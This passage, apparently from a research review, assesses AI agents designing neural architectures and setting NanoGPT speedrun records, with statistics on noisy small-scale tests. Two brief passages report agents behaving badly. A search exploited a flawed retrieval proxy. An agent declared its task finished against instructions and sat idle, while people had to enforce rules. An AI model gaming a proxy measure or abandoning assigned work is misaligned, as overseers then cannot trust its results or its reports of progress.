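| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.05 | 53.90% | 59.11% | 32.47% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 16.05 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
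| CFDN | 15.74 | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

CFDN leads in every column, and the equal computation makes this a fairer test than ASI-ARCH's. But it beats the best human design in each column by only 0.2 to 0.6 points of accuracy. Each model was trained with a single seed, so chance could account for some of the lead.

The 150-million-parameter results show how a search can exploit a weak test. To save time, the search measured retrieval by giving the model the first token of the answer and checking whether it completed the rest. On the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98% by this measure. When it had to produce the whole answer, it scored 1%, against 19% for Gated DeltaNet-2. CFDN had the better average across all the retrieval tasks (29.8% against 25.8%), but its lead was much smaller than under the search's measure (50.0% against 28.9%). The weakness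 on the simplest task disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where CFDN scored 99.6%.

### Image classifiers and specialised tasks

AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, combines a language model with ageing evolution. The language model refines its starting design until the results stop improving. It then marks as many as 20 places in the network as slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each, and evolution searches for the best combination. This allows at most 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations, roughly as many as in the DARTS space. An early version with a slot for every operation allowed up to 10⁹⁰, which Jeong and colleagues considered far too many.

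AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, ahead of published baselines that included expert designs. Before evolution, the language model's own design beat the best published baseline on 10 of them. On CIFAR-100, that design had an error of 16.74%, which evolution lowered to 15.50%, compared with 19.39% for the expert design. On seven of the tasks, the model was not told the name or subject of the data. It worked out the subject of only one, a chess dataset, so it was probably not recalling a published solution for the other six. Each main result comes from a single run.

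*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts without a seed design or a search space. One agent proposes an architecture, another codes it, and the system stores every design in a family tree. The designs it found had error rates of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, and beat the strongest listed baseline on all six medical-imaging tasks. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to interpret because even a random design from the DARTS search space, trained with a strong recipe, had a lower error rate in 2019.

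### AlphaEvolve's faster kernels

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite code and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the versions that score best. Its best-known contribution to AI training is a faster kernel, a low-level routine that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

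AlphaEvolve's work has therefore benefited a leading model without changing its architecture. A faster kernel computes the same result in less time and leaves the network's operations and connections unchanged, so it isn't a component change by the definitions used here either.

*ArchAgent* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve for computer architecture, the design of processors, rather than neural network architecture. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for which data a processor should drop from its cache, and a simulator measured how many instructions the processor completed per cycle.

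Evolutionary coding agents can also search for neural architectures, although general-purpose ones seem to do this poorly. Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH, which they built for this task, with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Both systems used the same language model and had 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-ARCH's best design had a loss 6.4% below DeltaNet's, and OpenEvolve's best had a loss 0.9% below.

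### One agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, by Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin of University College Dublin, is the most detailed record of how an agent behaves over a long project. They gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve a vision Transformer that was allowed to compare only channels, the features that the network computes at each position in an image. Ordinary vision Transformers compare the positions themselves. The researchers chose this constraint because most published advice would not apply. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time.

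After the early feed-forward layer that brought most of its gain on CIFAR-10, progress slowed sharply:

| Experiments | Ideas that helped | Average gain per successful idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

During the long plateau, the agent kept adjusting settings even though this no longer improved accuracy. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers, allowed it to change the code more freely and asked it for ideas grounded in the literature. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to rise again. The gains were still small, averaging 0.19 points per successful idea. Because the researchers made all three changes at once, their study can't show which of them mattered.

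On ImageNet, the agent had two successes in 18 attempts, and accuracy rose only from 77.65% to 77.91%. The larger gain came from adapting Linformer, an attention design published in 2020. The agent's next five ideas were narrow variations on it, and all failed. Its notes from this period included advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another small variation.

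Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own rules, which required the agent, after each experiment, to keep the change if accuracy improved and discard it otherwise. This kind of greedy search would probably have missed the Transformer. It cannot accept a worse design on the way to a better one, or combine two changes that fail separately.

Other habits seem to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row, even when the rules allowed another bold one. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to well-known papers. It also ignored several directions listed in its instructions until people prompted it again. The researchers warn that they used their own judgement to divide the habits between the two causes, based on one run with no human researcher for comparison.

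### Choosing the next experiment

Several newer systems try to avoid greedy search. EvoTreeNAD keeps weak designs in its family tree and decides which branch to extend by looking at each branch's descendants. The value of a branch is the average reward of its best members, say the top half. Suppose three branches contain four designs each, with these made-up rewards:

| Branch | Rewards | Average | Average of top half | Best |
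|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A search using the plain average would extend branch B, because A's two failures lower its average. A search using the single best design would extend C, whose one success may have been luck. The top-half rule picks A, which has repeatedly produced good designs. Yu and colleagues proved that choosing by the single best design amounts to greedy search, and their rule beat both alternatives in a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10.

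Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the 16 agents. The next experiment goes to the agent with the highest value of

r̄ᵢ + c√(log N / Nᵢ)

Here r̄ᵢ is agent i's average reward, Nᵢ is its number of attempts, N is the team's total, and recent attempts count for more than old ones. The first term favours agents whose ideas have worked, the second favours agents that have had few attempts, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

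They removed parts of this organisation one at a time to see which mattered. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on their combined search measure. The score fell to 0.76 when agents simply took turns, to 0.56 without private notes and to 0.54 without field briefings. The team without briefings found its best design on attempt 22 of 80 and never improved on it, while the full team found CFDN on attempt 68.

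These results favour variety among the agents, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 1.04 and 0.54 suggests. Each arrangement was run only once, and the search measure included the flawed retrieval test, which accounts for much of CFDN's apparent improvement.

### How new are the designs?

Xu and colleagues describe ASI-ARCH as a shift from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation". They argue that the system forms its own hypotheses, writes the code and learns from the results, instead of choosing from a menu of operations. They also report that it found successful designs at a nearly constant rate throughout the search and that its rules carried over to other kinds of model. Pepe and colleagues call their results a clear step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

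The agents do have more freedom than earlier searches had. But the parts of the best-documented designs are familiar:

| Design | Human-made parts | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH's best design | DeltaNet's memory, local and global paths, gates | Separate gates that let the paths work at the same time, and a memory span for each head |
| AIRA hybrids | Transformer and Mamba layers | The arrangement of the layers |
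| CFDN | Gated DeltaNet-2, an added memory term from a 2026 paper | The order of the two updates, and adjustments to how the memory is addressed and corrected |
| Dublin vision model | Feed-forward layers, Linformer's low-rank attention | Adaptation to attention between channels |

The labels that a language model gave to ASI-ARCH's components support the same conclusion. It traced 51.7% of all components to the human literature and classed 10.1% as original. Among components in the 105 selected designs, it classed only 6.6% as original. Those designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions and rarely used exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field, and it may well be. But the lower share of original components also means that the system's more original ideas tended to do worse, at least in short tests on small networks.

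Safdar and Saadeldin similarly wrote that their agent selected ideas from the literature and adapted them, and they compared it to a well-read research assistant. The agent rejected one standard assumption, that attention works better with several heads, after two experiments showed the opposite for channels, but they list an earlier paper that had made the same choice. They also ask whether the agent's "independent" rediscoveries are only patterns from its training data. Their experiment can't answer this, because that data probably included the earlier papers.

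CFDN is the best evidence that agents can do more than repeat what they have read. The idea for its extra vector came from a paper written by humans, but four agents developed it over several rounds. One version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but hurt retrieval and common-sense reasoning. An agent briefed on predictive representations used that failure to argue for the opposite order, which led to the final design. The agent was reasoning from new experimental evidence, although the change is small.

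Prompting a model for an original design is easier than checking whether the design is original. The prompts in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) require every design to contain a fundamentally new structural principle, forbid minor variations and include a question about what result would disprove the idea. ASI-ARCH's novelty check compares a proposal only with the system's own earlier proposals, so a design that repeats a published one could pass.

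Using old parts does not disqualify these designs, since the Transformer also used them. The Transformer stood out for the size of its improvement and how widely others adopted it, and the agents' designs are far behind on both. CFDN and the Dublin changes are component changes. Some ASI-ARCH designs and the AIRA hybrids alter the routes that information takes, so they could become major innovations if most leading models adopted them.

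There is little sign yet that other groups have confirmed or adopted these designs. Xu and colleagues reran a shorter version of their search twice with a different language model, and the two runs improved at nearly the same rate. This supports the reliability of the search, but it does not independently confirm that the published designs are better. All 105 designs are public, so other groups could test them. Liu and colleagues, who worked on the same kind of layer a year later, cited ASI-ARCH but compared CFDN only with human designs. The linear-attention layers in Kimi K3 are also a human design. Developers of closed models could be using agent-designed layers without saying so.

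## AI agents against human records in language-model training

Unlike the tests of agent-designed architectures, the NanoGPT speedrun, the small-model training contest that Gundlach analysed, has a long history of human results on the same problem. By June 2026, AI systems had set several of its records, mostly by adjusting or combining published ideas, and none of these records introduced a major new architecture. Most human records were modest too, so the contest is weaker evidence of a gap between people and agents than it first seems.

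### How the speedrun works

On the main track, contributors train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text with eight H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the loss on held-out text reaches 3.28. Contributors may change the architecture, the optimizer, the training schedule and the low-level code. Each record is a public edit to the previous record's code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

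Early records came mostly from architecture changes, and later ones shifted towards attention, parallel computation, optimizers and low-level code. A leading contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, describes several architecture changes from 2025. One, the "smear module", came from noticing that some attention heads do little except attend to the previous token, which takes a lot of computation to move information by one position. The module instead adds a small, gated share of each token's vector to the next one, and the model learned an average share of about 7%. Another change lets the model subtract part of its earlier layers' output just before predicting, because information that helps later layers may not help the final answer. Each of these two changes saved about two seconds or less.

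These are small component changes, and they do not seem to have become standard in large models. The best-known idea from the speedrun is Muon, which was later used to train models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but it is an optimizer rather than an architecture change.

### Where the ideas came from

The table sorts the 77 records by the origin of their main idea. The speedups multiply to about 31, allowing for rounding.

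| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a technique from a paper or software library directly | A faster attention library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Changes existing work significantly | Skip connections borrowed from an image-processing network | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Muon; paired-head attention | 1.6 times |

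On a logarithmic scale, invented ideas account for only about a seventh of the speedup. Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. In a separate ranking by how non-obvious each idea was, shallow and moderate changes account for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. Both sets of labels are one person's judgements, made with help from Claude Code, so someone else might classify some records differently.

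Invented ideas also take more work. A language model's estimates of the labour behind each record suggest that an imported idea takes about two hours for each 1% of speedup, and an invented one about eight times as long. These estimates are speculative and leave out the work behind the papers that contributors imported from, but they fit what contributors describe. For example, the inventor of paired-head attention spent about three days of a Christmas break on some 30 ideas. Most failed, and the one that worked cut the time by 3.1%.

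### Records set by AI systems

The official history credits an AI system, alongside a human, with four of the 77 records:

| Record | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | More efficient distributed training and gates on skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | A faster routine for computing the loss |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access in a low-level routine |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter sequences early in training |

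Hiverge's gates are the only architecture change among the AI agents' changes. The network already had skip connections that fed earlier layers' output into later layers at full strength. The new gates scaled these connections, starting at 0.18, which made the model worse early in training but better at the end. Station found that the compiled code had not been applying one of the settings for months.

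All four records used imported or adapted ideas, and none ranked as deep. Agents may have shallower ideas than people, or deep ideas may just be rare. Four cases are too few to tell. If agents used invented ideas as often as recent human contributors, who did so in a third of their records, the chance that none of the four records would use one is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The history also doesn't show how closely people directed the systems, how much computation the systems used or how many attempts failed.

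People and AI systems have both set records since then. In May 2026, three students at Yale reached 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. They added a learned gate to each head of a variant of attention, which saved 0.6 seconds. In June, an automated system built by Recursive cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed on Backlist. Paired-head attention gave about the same gain. No faster time on the main track seems to be public as of early December 2026, but submissions can remain unmerged for some time, so a newer claim may exist.

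### Agents that start from a human record

Another way to compare agents with people is to give both the same starting code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the early speedrun history into 19 tasks. Each agent received one record's code and tried to match the next record. The score was the fraction of the human speedup that it recovered:

(tᵢ − t′) / (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁)

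Here tᵢ is the old record's training time, tᵢ₊₁ is the next record's, and t′ is the agent's. If people cut the record from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reached 190, it would score 50%.

Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. The best one, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 40% when given pseudocode of the human change and 46% when also given a text description and a short paper about it. In a separate test, where the agent had to build each new record on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. These models are now well out of date, so the results are mainly useful for measuring how much agents have improved since.

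In 2026, Intology, the company behind Locus, ran newer agents for about 2.7 days each without internet access. *NanoGPT-Bench* reports that they recovered 9.3% of the progress people made over five months. The agents used most of their computation to tune settings. Some discussed algorithmic changes more often but tended to avoid implementing them. The 9.3% is better than it sounds, because 2.7 days is about 2% of five months.

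A better-funded test had a similar result. Six agents started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. After repeated runs to rule out lucky results, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models had gained nothing. Interviews with contributors suggest that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for a 1% gain, so $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4%, though this estimate is very uncertain. The agents were allowed to change the architecture, but among their main changes, the closest to an architectural change was a shorter attention window late in training. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, although most were small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models.

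#### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this kind of experiment famous in March 2026 with a system called autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training code of a small language model and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut its training time by 11%, an average of about half a percent each. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.09 times from RMSNorm alone, so the 20 changes together gave roughly the same gain as one simplified normalization step. The comparison is loose because the two measurements used different models and baselines.

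Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating machine-learning choices, which includes neural architecture search. Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. He is right that agents have more freedom, since a search over a fixed set of options could not have made most of these changes. But so far this freedom has added more to the variety of the improvements than to their size. The old searches also deserve more credit than Karpathy gave them, since they helped produce successful models such as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3.

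Autoresearch has since become a benchmark. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that its system lowered the best loss on it from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. Training reached the old loss 1.3 times as fast, a much larger speedup than any in the two speedrun tests above.

### Experiments on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run the two largest public experiments of this kind. Both used a separate speedrun track that measures training steps instead of time and lets contributors change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and a few other settings. The architecture is fixed, so no agent could have produced a new one. The experiments are still useful evidence about whether agents invent methods when they have the chance.

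The first experiment, in May 2026, used two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The standard Muon optimizer needed 3,500 training steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's archive of the runs, *experiments autonomous speedrunning*. People lowered the record to 2,990 while the agents worked. Opus then reached 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record at the time.

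Both agents relied heavily on human work, because they could read other people's submissions. Opus's best result came mainly from a variant of Muon that someone had recently submitted. Opus had stopped working, and it found the variant only because the researchers restarted it and it then checked for new submissions. In another part of the experiment, the agents could try only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

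The agents weren't fully autonomous. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method it was stuck on. During the first run, Opus repeatedly treated the task as finished, despite instructions to continue, and sat idle for about 22 hours. GPT-5.5 kept working but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Both tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. A careful round of removals improved Opus's record by about 20 steps.

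#### The August experiment

In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. By then the best human claim had fallen to 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and reach an average loss slightly below the target, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

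| Model | Best result after 24 hours (steps) | Final result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

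The final results overstate the differences between some models, because the researchers usually started at least three runs for each and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to come from variation between runs.

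None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models often dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Greedy search can't find such pairs, so this is among the more encouraging signs for automated architecture search.

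GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the May experiment and 3,234 in the August one, when it had no access to human submissions. The August run lasted only about a day, so the lack of access can't explain all of the difference. The result still fits Prime Intellect's earlier conclusion that agents needed new human records to keep improving, but Fable 5 got much further without them.

Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the contest or from a real limit of the models. The contest's small scale is probably not the whole explanation, since people invented Muon while working on the main track. But nearly two years of public effort produced only one famous invention, so even an agent as inventive as the people might produce none in a few days.

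### Choosing experiments

In the speedrun, a good result can come from good ideas, good code or more experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model or person being tested described each experiment, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and training language models, and each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

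The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

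The quality of the final result has improved much more steadily. Measured against the expert's final score, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. This second measure is probably more relevant to architecture, where finding something that people have not found matters more than matching them quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes:

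- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
- **Modified:** at least one part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 agent submissions was an invention, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments in the best runs. The human submissions had no inventions either: 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore can't show that people are more inventive than models, at least within 40 GPU-hours. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one modified submission in 30. Modified submissions tend to appear in runs with higher multipliers.

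The tasks are easier to measure than much real research. In four of them, the researchers hid the scoring method, so the models had to judge their own progress. The multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half or more, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. Strong human participants measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

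TasteVal gives every participant the problem, so it can't measure the ability to choose one. The nearest evidence on that ability comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers. Agreement is an imperfect test because researchers can share a mistaken preference, as they might about a proposal for an unusual architecture.

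## What small-scale tests can and cannot detect

Most of the searches described so far judged designs by a proxy task, such as training a small network for a short time. When many candidates are tested this way, a design with no real advantage can come first by luck, and a design that helps only in large models can look like a failure. Researchers can correct the first error with fairly little compute by repeating runs, but correcting the second takes larger runs. Both errors are mostly absent in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof exactly, and AI systems have made much bigger discoveries there than in architecture.

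### The luckiest of 1,773 designs

ASI-ARCH tried 1,773 designs. If all of them were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would still be expected to lie about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. This expected gap grows slowly with the number of designs, from 2.5 standard deviations for 100 designs to 3.9 for the 12,800 that Zoph and Le trained.

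Identical runs in Tencent's 2026 retest varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. With that much noise, the best of 1,773 equally good designs would look 0.68 points better than average, slightly more than CFDN's largest lead over the best human design.

The usual 5% significance test is too lenient, because about 89 of the 1,773 designs would pass it by luck. A threshold strict enough for 1,773 comparisons requires a lead of about four standard deviations, or 0.8 points, and would reject most real improvements. A better approach is to retrain promising designs with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The table assumes that no design has a real advantage and that the baseline's true score is known.

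| Procedure | Training runs | Winner's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| One run for each design | 1,773 | 0.68 points |
| Five runs for each design, averaged | 8,865 | 0.30 points |
| One run each, then five fresh runs for each of the top 20 | 1,873 | 0.17 points |
| The same, then five more fresh runs for the winner alone | 1,878 | 0 on average |

The last procedure removes the bias completely with just 6% more runs than the first, but only if researchers ignore the earlier scores. Averaging the lucky 0.68 with four new runs would still leave an apparent lead of 0.14 points.

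Real searches include some designs that do help. Suppose true gains vary among designs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the noise is still 0.2. On average, 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%, of an observed lead would then be real. The winner would appear 0.76 points better than average but would really be about 0.15 points better. Confirming a gain that small at two standard errors would take about 14 runs each of the winner and the baseline.

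ASI-ARCH and CFDN retrained their chosen designs at a larger size, which removes most of this bias. The difference between two single runs still has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points at the noise level assumed here, so small leads remain uncertain. Repeated runs can't correct for a bad test. CFDN would have done well on the flawed retrieval test used in its search with any number of seeds, so a confirmation should also use different tests.

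### How well cheap tests rank designs

Even without noise, a short test may put designs in the wrong order. Researchers measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. For n designs,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a design's two ranks. Suppose a short test ranks five designs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and full training ranks the same designs 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. That is a fairly high correlation, but the short test's favourite is only the third best design.

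A proxy can also have a high correlation with accuracy just by separating bad designs from decent ones. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) therefore reports the correlation both for all designs and for the most accurate 5%.

According to *FEAR* (2021), most architecture searches rank candidates by shortened training. *RANK-NOSH* (2021) measured how well this works in NAS-Bench-201, a space of 15,625 image classifiers. After a few passes through the data, the correlation with full training reached 0.6 on all three datasets, and it rose steadily after that. If quality and scores from shortened training are roughly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, a search that picks the top scorer among 1,773 designs would get one about two standard deviations above average in quality, while the best design would be about 3.4 above. The chosen design would rank somewhere between 30th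 and 40th.

Some proxies score networks without training them. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) does this by measuring how correlated an untrained network's responses to different inputs are. Its reported improvement over the best earlier method implies an average correlation of about 0.83 between score and trained performance across three image datasets. But every proxy it tested did much worse on NAS-Bench-101, a larger space, and four went from a positive correlation to a negative one, so a search using any of those four would have favored worse designs.

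The choice of shortcut also affects how well a small-scale test ranks designs. *EcoNAS* (2020) found that, for the same number of training steps, training on many images a few times each ranks designs better than training on a few images many times. Narrowing the network was also more reliable than shrinking the images. Larger proxies are not always more accurate, though. In *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020), which compared proxy and full-size versions of 150 designs, the correlation for nine-cell proxies rose with network width up to 16 channels, then fell.

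All these measurements come from image classifiers that differ only in a few operations and connections. They probably overstate how well a small test would rank language-model designs that work in different ways, because such designs may improve at different rates as they grow.

### An idea that loses small and wins large

Suppose a new design has the compute-equivalent gain

f(C) = 0.8 (C/C₀)^0.1

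where C₀ is the computation used in the search's test. At C₀ the gain is 0.8, so the new design needs 1.25 times as much computation as the old one to match it.

| Computation, relative to the test | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 9.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 2.53 |

The design matches the baseline at 9.3 times the test's computation, C₀, and has a gain of about 1.6 at 1,000 times. A search that tests only at C₀ discards it and might keep a rival with a constant gain of 1.1, which the design overtakes at about 24 times C₀. Repeating the test with more seeds makes this error more likely, because it gives stronger evidence that the design is worse at C₀.

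The last row of the table applies to ASI-ARCH. Its test of a 20-million-parameter network on a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training a typical notable model of 2023 took about 100,000 times as much.

Testing each design at both C₀ and 10C₀ would reveal the trend, because the gain rises from 0.80 to 1.01. This takes 11 times as much compute as testing at C₀ alone. It also needs precise measurements, because a 20% drop in efficiency raises the part of the loss above its floor by only about 2%, given the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for Transformers. Methods that start with short runs and continue only the best designs don't help, because they drop this design in the first round.

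It is unclear how often a method's effect reverses between small and large scale. The Transformer's did not, since it was already about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt at small scale and help at large scale, but they did not find one. The closest real case is OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing computation between model size and data, whose error did almost no harm at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the error partly to the small models used to derive the rule. Conversely, Forethought cites a case where filtering the training data helped with little computation and hurt with a lot.

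Small tests often predict the results of larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. It also points out that small runs alone can't show whether such a prediction will hold, so someone has to run the larger experiment.

Larger experiments may also make ideas easier to notice. Forethought argues that when an idea's gain grows with scale, even a poor implementation of it will beat a carefully tuned baseline if the test is big enough. For example, a badly implemented Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scales. This favours companies that can afford large tests, whether people or AI systems propose the designs.

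### How much computation past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation behind 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the training runs in the paper that introduced it. Eight of the 36 are architectural:

| Innovation | Year | FLOPs in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
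| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Adjusted rotary encoding for longer texts | 2023 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek's fine-grained mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

An H100 GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At that rate, a single GPU could repeat all the Transformer paper's training in about 11 hours, but repeating the training for latent attention would take about five years. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of computation, the total used for each grew about 2.5-fold a year.

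These figures suggest that an agent with a modest budget could have tested the Transformer. ASI-ARCH's 1,773 small tests together used about five times as much computation as the whole 2017 Transformer paper, but the paper's smaller main model alone used about 28 times as much as any one of those tests. In about 20 hours, 1,000 H100s running at full speed could give each of 1,773 candidates as much computation as the whole paper used. A large AI company could easily do this.

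Barnett also calculated that about half of the 36 innovations used less computation than training GPT-2. That share may not hold for future discoveries, because the estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale, which use most of the computation when researchers don't know in advance which idea will work. But researchers with plenty of computation may have used more than they needed, so the rising totals don't show that new ideas require bigger experiments.

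### Where checking is cheap and exact

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis independently.

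No experiment could have found the advantage of OpenAI's algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof covers inputs of every size, so it doesn't depend on the scale of testing, but nobody can prove in this way how well a new architecture will predict text after training.

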